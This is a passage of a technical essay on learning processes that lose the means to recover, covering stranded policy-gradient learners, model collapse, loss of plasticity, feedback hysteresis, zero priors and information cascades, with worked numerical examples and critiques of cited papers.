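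A real network shows a similar gradual loss. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) trained a classifier of handwritten digits for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same digit for every image. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with policy gradient, rewarding correct answers. The longer the classifier had trained on the single digit, the more errors it still made at the end. This resembles the misled learner after the correction, except that the bad start came from wrong labels rather than a wrong reward.

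### The eight combinations

Being at rest, serving the goal and being recoverable can combine in eight ways. To sort examples from the model, we need a threshold for each:

- A learner is at rest if its score changes by less than 0.002 over the next 1,000 steps.
- It serves the goal if the true value of its choices is within 0.02 of the best available.
- It is recoverable if ordinary training on a correct score brings the better option to even odds within 10,000 steps. For a learner that already serves the goal, the test is whether it could do this after the two options swapped values.

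| At rest? | Goal served? | Recoverable? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled learner after 2,000 steps |
| Yes | Yes | No | Settled learner after 5 million steps |
| Yes | No | Yes | Misled learner after 2,000 steps |
| Yes | No | No | Misled learner after 5 million steps, or the stranded learner |
| No | Yes | Yes | Settled learner after 100 steps |
| No | Yes | No | Two kinds of question: a settled learner after 5 million steps on one, and after 100 steps on the other |
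| No | No | Yes | Stranded learner once B's probability has reached 10% |
| No | No | No | Two kinds of question: the stranded learner on one, and a settled learner just starting at even odds on the other |

Two of these combinations can occur only in a learner with a separate θ for each kind of question, and such a learner counts as recoverable only if it can recover on both kinds. With a single θ, the factor p(1 − p) controls both the current speed of learning and the time needed to recover, so a learner that is still visibly changing can also recover soon. A larger system can keep improving on one task while having almost no chance of recovering on another, and its average score would not show this.

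### Sampling noise

The model uses expected updates, but real learners usually learn from their own sampled choices. Suppose the stranded learner does this and subtracts a baseline of 0.8 from each score. Choosing A then changes nothing, so θ doesn't move at all until the learner first tries B. Each choice of B raises θ by about 0.2 and makes B about 22% more likely. Reaching even odds takes about 70 choices of B, which requires about 5.5 million attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 million, so sampling hardly changes the timescale.

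The baseline cancels out of the expected update, but it affects how likely the learner is to never try B. With a baseline of 0, every choice of A earns a positive reward and makes A slightly more likely. The chance that the learner has not tried B after five million attempts is 13%, compared with 0.7% for a baseline of 0.8.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this effect of a low baseline "committal" behaviour. They studied a two-option learner with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 and a sampled natural gradient. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the share that settled on the worse option rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They prove that such a learner can pick the worse option forever, so the method that escapes in 90 steps with exact gradients can fail permanently with sampled ones. To prevent this, they sample every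 option often enough, whatever the current policy prefers, and reweight the results.

The ordinary policy gradient is safer in this respect. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with sampled updates and any constant learning rate, the probability of the best option tends to 1, though this can still take millions of steps. Noise in the rewards doesn't shorten this wait much. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that both the expected update and its variance vanish when the policy is nearly certain.

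### More options and shared parameters

With two options and exact gradients, the better option's probability never falls, but a learner with three options can first move towards the second-best. Mei and colleagues' paper on convergence rates gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.149, and each option's parameter changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds that average. This product is 0.0085 for the best option and 0.038 for the second-best, so the second-best option's parameter grows more than four times as fast. The learner took more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best option. A learner with only the top two options, the same learning rate and a 1% starting probability on the best would take about 1,350 steps to reach 50%.

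Mei and Osband explain that bad options prolong the trap by pulling the average reward below that of the mediocre option the learner prefers, which makes that option still more likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, prove that with K options, where K is at least 3, and a starting probability x for the best one, the learner can need at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps to escape. With three options and a starting probability of one in a million, that is about a trillion steps, ignoring constants. While the learner settles on the second-best option, the best option's probability falls to around x^(K−1).

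They also show that older data can help. If the learner trains on reward-weighted attempts from one fixed policy for about 1/x steps before collecting new ones, the total falls to the order of (1/x) log(1/x), or about 14 million steps in this example. Each batch weights the best option most heavily, so that option's share grows with each batch.

Having many options may also explain how a learner becomes stranded. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation with two good options of nearly equal value and many bad ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the learner can come to favour one of the good options at random while it is abandoning the bad ones. It then behaves like a two-option learner, possibly with a very small probability of choosing the better option.

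In a neural network, the options also share parameters across situations. Schaul and colleagues analyse a learner that faces two situations, each with a different right answer, and has one shared parameter that favours the same answer in both. Progress in one situation can then stall or reverse progress in the other. The learner often masters one situation, then stays on a long plateau before learning the other. Training on the right answers removes the plateau, even with the parameters still shared. Sharing parameters can also help when training on one task makes the right answer to another more likely. That may be why easier examples rescued Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search model.

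Sharing parameters between situations also complicates repairs to the update rule. Mei and Osband speed up escape by giving less weight to rare choices that do worse than average or, in the extreme version, by dropping all worse-than-average choices. They also give an example where this fails. An action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in another, equally common one, and a single parameter sets the action's probability in both. Ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the action, which brings the average reward to 0. The extreme version discards most of the evidence from the large losses and settles on taking the action one time in eleven, for an average reward of about −4.1.

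## How learners lose the means to recover

The stranded two-option learner always keeps some probability on the better option, so it will recover with enough training or the right examples. Other learners lose more. A model that trains on its own output can lose whole types of output. A network that trains for a long time can lose its ability to learn from new data. A system that keeps reinforcing its most common choices can cross a threshold beyond which an even spread of choices is no longer stable. Researchers have called all of these losses irreversible, but each claim depends on which interventions they considered.

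### Types that vanish in resampling

Suppose each generation of a model produces n outputs, and the next generation learns to reproduce exactly the mix of types among them. Let diversity be the chance that two outputs drawn at random from a model are of different types.

With probability 1/n, two draws from the new model copy the same training output, so they are of the same type. Otherwise they copy two separate training outputs, which were independent draws from the previous model. Hence

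expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity

With n = 100, diversity falls by an average of 1% per generation. If the first 100 outputs are all of different types, it develops like this:

| Generations of resampling | Expected diversity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

The number of types falls faster. Each type has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in the next 100 outputs, so about 37 of the 100 types vanish in the first generation. A vanished type has a probability of zero from then on, so resampling cannot bring it back. Sampling at a higher temperature can't either, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

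After about 200 generations on average, all 100 outputs are of one type. This is an *absorbing state*, which a process cannot leave under its own rule. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such a process is certain to end this way, and that each type's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

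Outside data can reverse the loss. Suppose each output has a probability u of coming from an outside source that always supplies a new type. Then

expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × [1 − (1 − u)² × (1 − old diversity)]

With n = 100 and u = 0.01, an average of one output per generation comes from outside, and diversity settles at 0.66. A model that has collapsed to a single type reaches half that level in 23 generations. But the lost types return only if the outside source still has them.

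Sampling noise causes collapse slowly when each generation produces many outputs. With n outputs per generation, diversity halves in about 0.69n generations, which is about 690,000 when n is a million. Rare types still disappear quickly, since at that size a type with a share of one in a million has a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation. If a model that trains on its own output gets much worse within ten generations, something else is probably contributing.

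### Faster collapse in real models

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degradation *model collapse*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from that collection, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Without any of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models degraded only slightly. But those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

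The models generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. This favours common text more strongly than ordinary sampling, so the experiment combined sampling noise with a systematic bias towards likely outputs.

Image generators can degrade in a different way, by losing the ability to produce new images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, using only the previous model's images to train each new one. When the series started from 32,768 photographs, the models at first produced new images, but after several rounds they could only copy their training images. With only 1,024 photographs to start from, they were already copying in the first round.

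The images gathered into many tight clusters while their overall range stayed fairly stable, so a measure of total variance would have missed most of the change. Shi and colleagues found that the entropy of the training images predicted how far the generated images were from their nearest training image, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation may arise because their entropy estimate also uses nearest-neighbour distances.

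### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that the error stays bounded if each generation adds to the earlier data instead.

Estimating an average shows how keeping old data limits the error when a model trains on its own output. Suppose the data come in batches of n, with the first batch real and each later one generated by the current model. If the standard deviation is σ, the average of each batch differs from that of its source by an expected squared error of about σ²/n. If each batch replaces the last, these errors add up without limit. If the model is fitted to all the batches so far, batch k has a weight of 1/k, so it adds only σ²/(nk²). For the batches after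 the first, the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.64, so the expected squared error never exceeds the first batch's by more than about 64%.

Keeping the original data therefore stops the damage from growing, but the estimate doesn't approach the truth. For that, the model needs new real data. Turgeman and Tirer ask how much it needs if nobody can tell the real data from the generated data. Their model fits a Gaussian distribution to all the data so far, then adds a batch that mixes real samples with samples from the fitted distribution. They prove that the fit converges to the truth if and only if this sum is infinite:

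sum over all batches of (real share of the batch) × (batch's share of the enlarged pool)

With equal batches, the t-th batch makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. Any fixed real share above zero is then enough to eliminate the error over time, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real share can even shrink towards zero, as slowly as 1/log t. If it shrinks like 1/√t, the corresponding sum is finite and a permanent error remains, even though the total amount of real data still grows without limit. In a simulation of 100,000 batches of ten, a share of 1/√t supplies about 6,300 real samples. These would give a good estimate by themselves, but the generated samples dilute them too much.

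Convergence can also be too slow to matter. If real data makes up a fixed share r of each batch, the t-th batch corrects only r/t of the remaining error. The error then shrinks like t⁻ʳ and its square like t⁻²ʳ. If r is above one half, ordinary sampling error determines the rate instead.

| Real share of each new batch | Pool growth needed to halve the squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 times |
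| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

With 1% real data, the model is certain to reach the truth eventually, and no budget would ever get it there.

This also limits how much accumulating data can repair. If a pool is already badly polluted and only 10% of the new data is real, the pool has to grow 32-fold to halve the squared error. Deleting the generated data works much better, if somebody can identify it. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, with a million samples and a real share of 5–10%, the real samples alone were worth about a thousand times as much as the mixed pool.

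They also trained a diffusion model on a growing mixture of real and generated images. Image quality improved on its starting level only when some of the new images were real, and it did so at every nonzero share of real images they tried. But when most of the new images were generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might fix this.

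### Is recovery from model collapse nearly impossible?

Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that "recovery is nearly impossible" once a generative model has collapsed. This is right for a model that can learn only from its own output, but too strong as a general statement, because the countermeasures they review include fresh real data and monitoring that triggers a return to an earlier version.

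If the original data survive, the trainers can use them to train a new model. Like restoring a checkpoint, this replaces the collapsed model instead of repairing it, but getting a working model this way requires a full training run.

It is less certain whether real data can repair the collapsed model itself. In *Silent Collapse*, every collapsed model remained far worse than those that had never collapsed, even with the largest budget of real text. A larger budget might have completed the repair, but Zhang didn't test one.

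He also retrained GPT-2, an older language model, on its own text for ten generations, and perplexity rose from 31 to 208. In a second run with 10% real text from the start, perplexity rose to 34 by the third generation and then fell to 30 by the tenth. A steady supply of real text can therefore reverse a mild decline, but this run never collapsed, so it doesn't show what would happen after a severe decline.

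### How a network stops being able to learn

A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data, while all the data it needs are still available. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured plasticity by training a network on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear classifier or worse.

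Plasticity can disappear on a single task too. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Although the physics stayed the same, changes in the ant's behaviour changed the data that the network learned from.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

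A network can lose the means to recover when many of its units become inactive, meaning that they output zero on every example and cannot become active again on their own. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen quickly. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images, then shuffled the labels. The network had to unlearn confident answers that were now wrong. This produced large updates that often shifted a unit's input in the same direction for every image, leaving many units inactive.

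**The weights grew.** Suppose a normalisation layer rescales a unit's input so that only the direction of its weight vector matters. If the vector becomes ten times as long, the gradient becomes a tenth as large, and a step of the same length turns the vector a tenth as far. Learning is therefore about a hundred times slower at the same learning rate.

**The effective rank fell.** If three units always produce outputs in the ratio 1:2:3, the next layer gets the same information three times. A network with many such units has fewer distinct features to use when learning a new task.

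Lyle and colleagues found causes missing from this list. Some units stay active but receive only positive inputs, which they pass on unchanged, so they act as linear units. Training a network to predict numbers with a large average also made later learning harder, even when the task stayed the same.

### Restoring plasticity

The causes are partly independent, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place. Weight decay keeps weights small, but it cannot by itself revive an inactive unit. If it shrinks the unit's weights and bias in the same proportion, the unit's input gets closer to zero but stays negative. *Shrink and Perturb*, an older method that Dohare and colleagues tested, therefore also adds a little random noise to the weights.

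*Continual backpropagation* restarts the units that contribute least. Each restarted unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, restarting about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues write that ordinary networks lose their diversity "gradually and irreversibly". Their experiments support this for ordinary training, but they applied the remedies from the start, which prevented the loss rather than reversing it. Lyle and colleagues say a network has lost plasticity if it learns less effectively than a randomly initialised one, but note that this loss need not be permanent. After they shuffled the labels, some silent units became active again as training continued.

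Restarting inactive units should also help a network that has already lost plasticity. Another method, plasticity injection, adds new trainable parts to the network. Resetting every weight restores plasticity but discards everything the network has learned.

Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse, while Lyle and colleagues prevented most of the loss in their image tasks by combining layer normalisation with weight decay. Both results could be right. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, normalised networks got worse at new tasks as their weights grew, so normalisation may need weight decay to work. In reinforcement learning, however, both groups found that weight decay could hinder learning. It made the simulated ant's weights so small that the ant could not settle on good behaviour.

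Whether a network can still learn also depends on the task, as Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They construct a network that responds differently to all but two of its possible inputs, so its rank is close to the maximum. None of its units respond to those two inputs, so when its only errors are on them, gradient descent makes no progress, although the network could learn other tasks well.

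One proposed measure uses the new task's labels and is high if the gradient is large relative to the loss and consistent across examples. Given two checkpoints from a regression experiment, it correctly predicted which would improve more in the next 100 steps 98% of the time, compared with 78% for the best of the other measures. It only predicts how ordinary training will go, so a low value does not mean that restarting units or changing the data would fail.

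### Changing the task in small steps

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the problem. Lyle and colleagues varied how many labels they randomised at once but kept the total number of changes the same. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but changing 10% caused a rapid decline.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested this further with random labels for handwritten digits. When the labels changed abruptly, a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, and accuracy stayed close to perfect.

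For example, suppose the one-parameter learner with minima at −1 and 1 has settled at 1, and a change in the task moves the whole loss curve 1.5 to the right. The minima are now at 0.5 and 2.5, with the boundary between their basins at 1.5. The learner is still at 1, to the left of that boundary, so it slides to 0.5. If the curve instead moves in three steps of 0.5 and the learner settles after each one, it stays in the same basin and arrives at 2.5. Liu and Mou prove a general version of this for small changes of a particular form.

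The digit experiment has another possible explanation. Halfway through each transition, the blended labels are equal for every class, so the network has to unlearn its confident predictions before it learns new ones. That might preserve its plasticity regardless of how gradual the change is. But Liu and Mou also made gradual changes by mixing examples from the old and new tasks, without a neutral stage, and this largely preserved plasticity too. All of these methods prevent the loss of plasticity, but none of the experiments tests whether gradual change can repair a network that is already stuck.

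### A threshold that depends on history

The third kind of loss comes from feedback. In Khanh and Hoa's model, each update raises each option's probability to the power α and mixes in a share β of evenly spread new data.

Suppose one option's probability is slightly above an even share, by an amount d. Raising it to the power α multiplies d by about α, and mixing in new data multiplies it by 1 − β. After one update, the excess is therefore

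(1 − β) × α × d

The even spread is stable if α is below 1/(1 − β). Above this threshold, any small imbalance grows until one option dominates.

Returning to the threshold does not always undo the collapse, because an even spread and a collapsed state can both be stable at the same settings. Whether the system is collapsed then depends on its history, which is called *hysteresis*. For 50 options and a sampling temperature of 0.9, so that α is 1/0.9 or about 1.11, solving the equation gives this:

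| Share of new data | Starting from a nearly even spread | Starting from a collapsed state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | collapses | stays collapsed |
| 10% to about 21% | returns to even | stays collapsed |
| Above about 21% | returns to even | returns to even |

Preventing collapse here takes 10% new data, while reversing it takes about 21%, roughly twice as much. With less than 10%, restoring a diverse checkpoint only postpones the next collapse.

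### Is the collapse irreversible?

Lowering α to 1 in Khanh and Hoa's equation reverses the collapse from any starting point, although in their March 2026 revision they call it irreversible for all feedback of this kind. With α = 1 and β = 0.003, every option's deviation from an even share halves in about 231 updates.

The range of α in which the outcome depends on history is also very narrow for this β. The even spread becomes unstable when α rises above 1.0030, and the collapsed state disappears when α falls below about 1.0013. Collapse therefore begins when the temperature falls below 0.9970 and ends when it rises above 0.9987, so sampling at a temperature of 1 is enough to reverse it.

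The paper supports "irreversible" with a "free-energy barrier" of 2.73 nats (units of entropy). That number is the difference in entropy between the even spread and the collapsed state, so it measures how much diversity the system has lost rather than how hard it is to recover. The paper also states that below the threshold the system can settle only in the even spread. This is slightly wrong, because both states are stable in a narrow range, but it directly contradicts the claim of irreversibility.

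Recovery at α = 1 can still be impractically slow or incomplete. The halving time is about 0.69/β updates, so if new variants arise at a rate of one in 100,000, as they might by genetic mutation, halving takes about 69,000 generations. Sampling noise can also keep diversity from fully recovering. With β = 0.003 and 100 outputs per generation, expected diversity settles at 0.37, compared with 0.98 for an even spread. With 10,000 outputs, it recovers to 0.96.

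The model's exact numbers should not guide the training of a real network. When Khanh and Hoa tested the model on a small transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the transformer collapsed only when α reached about 1.15 to 1.18, rather than the model's 1.003. They attribute the gap to the small vocabulary, but it must have another cause, because the formula for the threshold is the same for every vocabulary size and their direct simulation with 50 options gave 1.005.

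### Is there no early warning?

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This is called *critical slowing down*, and Khanh and Hoa trace its use as a warning sign to Marten Scheffer's *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* (2009). As recovery slows, successive measurements become more alike, and the effects of random disturbances accumulate, causing larger fluctuations. An observer can look for both effects without knowing where the tipping point is.

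Khanh and Hoa claim that their model gives no such warning. They argue that critical slowing down applies only to gradual transitions, whereas theirs is a sudden jump, and they state that recovery times stay finite up to the threshold. But the factor (1 − β)α that gives them the threshold is also the share of a small disturbance that remains after one update. With β = 0.003, it behaves like this:

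| α | Share of a disturbance left after one update | Updates until half of it is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.897 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 231 |
| 1.002 | 0.999 | about 690 |
| 1.003 | 0.99999 | about 77,000 |

The recovery time grows without limit as α approaches 1/(1 − β), which is what critical slowing down means. This slowing can also occur before a sudden jump. One of their examples of where the warning works is the fold, a tipping point at which a stable state disappears and the system jumps to another.

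Without disturbances, entropy stays at its maximum until the threshold, so monitoring only its average level would give no warning. To detect the approaching threshold, an observer has to disturb the system or study its natural fluctuations.

The warning can be a false alarm. If α rises from 0.9 to 1 and stays there, recovery becomes almost 40 times slower, but no collapse follows.

It can also miss a collapse. At a temperature of 0.9 with 15% new data, the even spread and the collapsed state are both stable. Small disturbances halve in 12 updates, so the system looks healthy. But if an accident raises the probability of one of the 50 options from 2% to 6%, that probability keeps growing until it reaches about 62%.

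The slowdown gives warning only if the system approaches the threshold gradually. If a team lowers the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in a single step, the system is past the threshold before anyone can measure a slowdown. Khanh and Hoa estimate that the language models in the model-collapse experiments were past it from the start, based on temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9. Shumailov and colleagues describe beam search instead, so the estimate may not apply. When a system starts past the threshold, the observer should look for diversity that falls from one generation to the next.

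### The precursors in *Silent Collapse*

To find a more direct warning of this kind, Zhang gave each generation of his story-writing model the same 2,000 prompts and measured the entropy of its predictions. An alarm went off when entropy fell below half its starting value or, in ambiguous cases, when the model's internal representations had almost stopped changing between generations. The alarm came before visible collapse in all five runs, with a median of generation 4 for the alarm and generation 6 for the collapse.

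The lead time depends on his lenient threshold for visible collapse, a fivefold rise in perplexity. When GPT-2 trained only on its own text, entropy fell below half at generation 4, and perplexity passed the fivefold mark three generations later, at generation 7. But perplexity had already more than doubled from its low point by generation 4, so anyone watching it would have noticed the change by then.

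The alarm may also reflect the training schedule. Zhang raised the share of generated text by 25 percentage points per generation, so generation 4 was the first to train on generated text alone. Someone who knew the schedule could have predicted trouble at generation 4 without measuring anything.

Entropy gave a false alarm in the GPT-2 run with 10% real text. It fell below half its starting value at generations 2 and 3, then rose again, and the model never collapsed.

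Zhang also built a system that reduces the share of generated text when entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. Randomly shuffling its schedule worked about as well (11.6), and a constant 27% share of generated text worked slightly better (10.9). Zhang objects that he knew to choose 27% only because the monitored system had averaged it. But a constant 50% share also prevented every collapse, with a perplexity of 13.7, so in this experiment even a rough guess at a safe share worked without any warning signal.

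## Beliefs that stop changing in individuals and groups

People and research communities also stop changing their minds, for good and bad reasons. Philosophers and economists often model a belief as a *credence*, a probability between 0 and 1, and an ideal reasoner as someone who updates credences by Bayes' rule. To get the new odds on a hypothesis, the reasoner multiplies the old odds by how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

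### When opinions merge

Two people with very different credences will often come to agree if they see the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over the infinite streams of data they might see. After n observations, their disagreement d is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event. If P gives a positive probability to everything that Q does, then according to Q, d shrinks to zero with probability 1 as n grows. If the reverse holds too, so that they agree on which events have positive probability, each person is certain that they will come to agree.

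QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, compares a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time with an optimist who expects 89%. After n tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9). In a simulation with a coin that landed heads 65% of the time, the gap after 600 tosses was about one percentage point. But d had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers events in the distant future, such as whether the long-run share of heads will exceed 64%. In this example d shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

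If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, their beliefs never get any closer. Each rules out the other's figure, and neither learns anything from the tosses.

People can also come to agree on something false. Suppose two people are both sure that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, the odds on 60% have grown by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷, so both people are practically certain of it, even if they started with very different odds. Their opinions have merged and settled on the wrong figure, and more tosses tend to make them surer of it.

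The theorem's guarantee therefore holds from the reasoners' own point of view. As *Essays on Learning and Induction* puts it, Bayesian agents are certain that shared inquiry will resolve their disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Gordon Belot objects that such theorems require people to be fully confident that they are good at something they are typically not good at.

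### A prior of zero

Neither person in the last example can discover that the true figure is 55%, because both gave it a credence of zero at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of the evidence, so the result is always zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a credence of 0 or 1 to anything except logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

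A tiny credence is very different from zero. Suppose each observation favours a hypothesis by two to one:

| Starting credence | After 20 observations | After 40 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 52% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 51% | 99.9999% |

Real evidence is usually more mixed. If a coin lands heads two thirds of the time under the true hypothesis and one third of the time under its rival, each head doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis and each tail halves them. Going from odds of one in a million to even odds then takes about 60 tosses on average.

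The stranded two-option learner took five million steps to cover the same distance. The Bayesian reasoner needs only 20 observations because its updates don't shrink at low credences and the evidence arrives whatever it believes. It would take much longer if it got an observation only by acting on the hypothesis, and did so with a probability equal to its current credence. Collecting the 20 observations would then take about two million opportunities to act on average, half of them before the first observation.

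Some philosophers turn Lindley's advice into a norm called *Regularity*, under which every logically consistent proposition deserves a credence above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a serious objection. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero to the claim that it is exactly fair, which seems reasonable. It also does little harm, because every interval around 50% still has positive credence. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, they are about 95% sure that the bias is between 49% and 51%. The people who considered only 40% and 60% gave no credence to any value near the truth.

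Ordinary Bayesian updating also sets some credences to zero, because it treats evidence as certain. If someone misreads a label and updates on the misreading, their credence in the correct reading drops to zero and no later evidence can restore it. A more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, avoids this by letting an observation raise a credence without making it 1.

A credence of zero is strictly irrecoverable if updating on evidence is the only intervention allowed, because its recoverability is then zero for any budget. But people can notice that they overlooked a hypothesis and decide to give it some credence. Bayes' rule doesn't determine when they should do this or how much credence they should give.

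### Giving up on the better option

A reasoner who rules nothing out can still stop learning if evidence is costly. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that learns about demand by trying different prices. He showed that the shop can settle permanently on the less profitable of two prices even if it experiments optimally.

A simpler example shows why. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and the experimenter at first considers the two rates equally likely. Each success with B multiplies the odds that it is the better option by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The best plan is to keep trying B until failures outnumber successes by some number m, then switch to A. A's results give no new information, so the experimenter never goes back to B.

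If B is in fact better, the chance that its failures ever outnumber its successes by m is (0.4/0.6)ᵐ. The best m depends on how much the experimenter cares about the future:

| Value of a success on the next trial, relative to this one | Best m | Chance of giving up on B if it is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 | 44% |
| 99% | 6 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1% |

The experimenter's reasoning is hard to fault. With m = 6, their credence that B is better is 8% when they give up, and 8% of experimenters who give up at that point are indeed wrong. They know this risk, and they can expect to lose more from further tests than they would gain. But this is a bad point to stop for anyone who wants to know which option is better.

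This state is also easy to leave. If B is better and somebody else pays for more tests, an average of about 30 will bring the experimenter back to even odds. The belief stopped changing because the experimenter stopped getting evidence, but an observer could easily mistake this for an unwillingness to learn.

### Information cascades

A group can stop gaining evidence even when every member has some. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a queue of people who decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal that is correct with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

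Suppose the practice is good and p = 0.7. The person at the front follows their own signal. The next person does the same if it agrees with the choice they have just seen, and otherwise tosses a coin. This gives:

- probability that both adopt: 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595
- probability that both reject: 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195
- probability that they differ: 0.21

Two adoptions are 3.05 times (0.595/0.195) as likely if the practice is good as if it is bad. A private signal against the practice is only 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as likely if it is bad as if it is good. Person three should therefore adopt regardless of their own signal. Others can't infer that signal from their choice, so everyone who follows is in the same position. Two rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the two choices differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next person.

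The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. One person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of any size does only slightly better. If 25 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

A wrong cascade never corrects itself in this model, but a little public information can break it. Even after a million adoptions, the public evidence is still only 3.05 to 1, because everyone after the pair that started the cascade was copying. A public report pointing the other way, with a 57% chance of being right, would be much weaker than any one person's signal. It would still reduce the public evidence to about 2.30 to 1, just below the strength of a private signal, so the next person would follow their own signal again.

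One report doesn't guarantee a correct cascade, because the new choices can lead to another wrong one. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if reports and private signals are both 75% accurate, the probability that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade is 0.81 with no reports, 0.86 with an average of one report per 1,000 people, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

People can also behave alike because dissenters are punished or because everyone benefits from a common standard, such as driving on the same side of the road. Both pressures grow as more people conform, but the evidence behind a cascade does not. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to change a group's behaviour. A small, credible piece of contrary evidence is a better test, because it should disrupt a cascade but have little effect on the other two kinds of conformity.

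### Communication that ends inquiry too early

Sharing the evidence itself prevents this kind of cascade, but sharing it widely can make a group less likely to settle on the better option. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted an economic model of learning from neighbours to scientific communities. In the usual set-up, as *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes it, method A succeeds half the time and method B slightly more often. Scientists test whichever method they currently favour and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities, such as a ring in which each scientist hears from only two others, were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better method.

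A variant of the earlier example shows how this can happen. Ten scientists know that A succeeds half the time, and each starts with odds of 3 to 1 that B succeeds 60% of the time rather than 40%. A scientist gives up on B when the failures they know of outnumber the successes by three or more. In each round, everyone who still favours B tests it once. If B is better, the results are:

| | Ten isolated scientists | Ten scientists who share everything |
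| --- | --- | --- |
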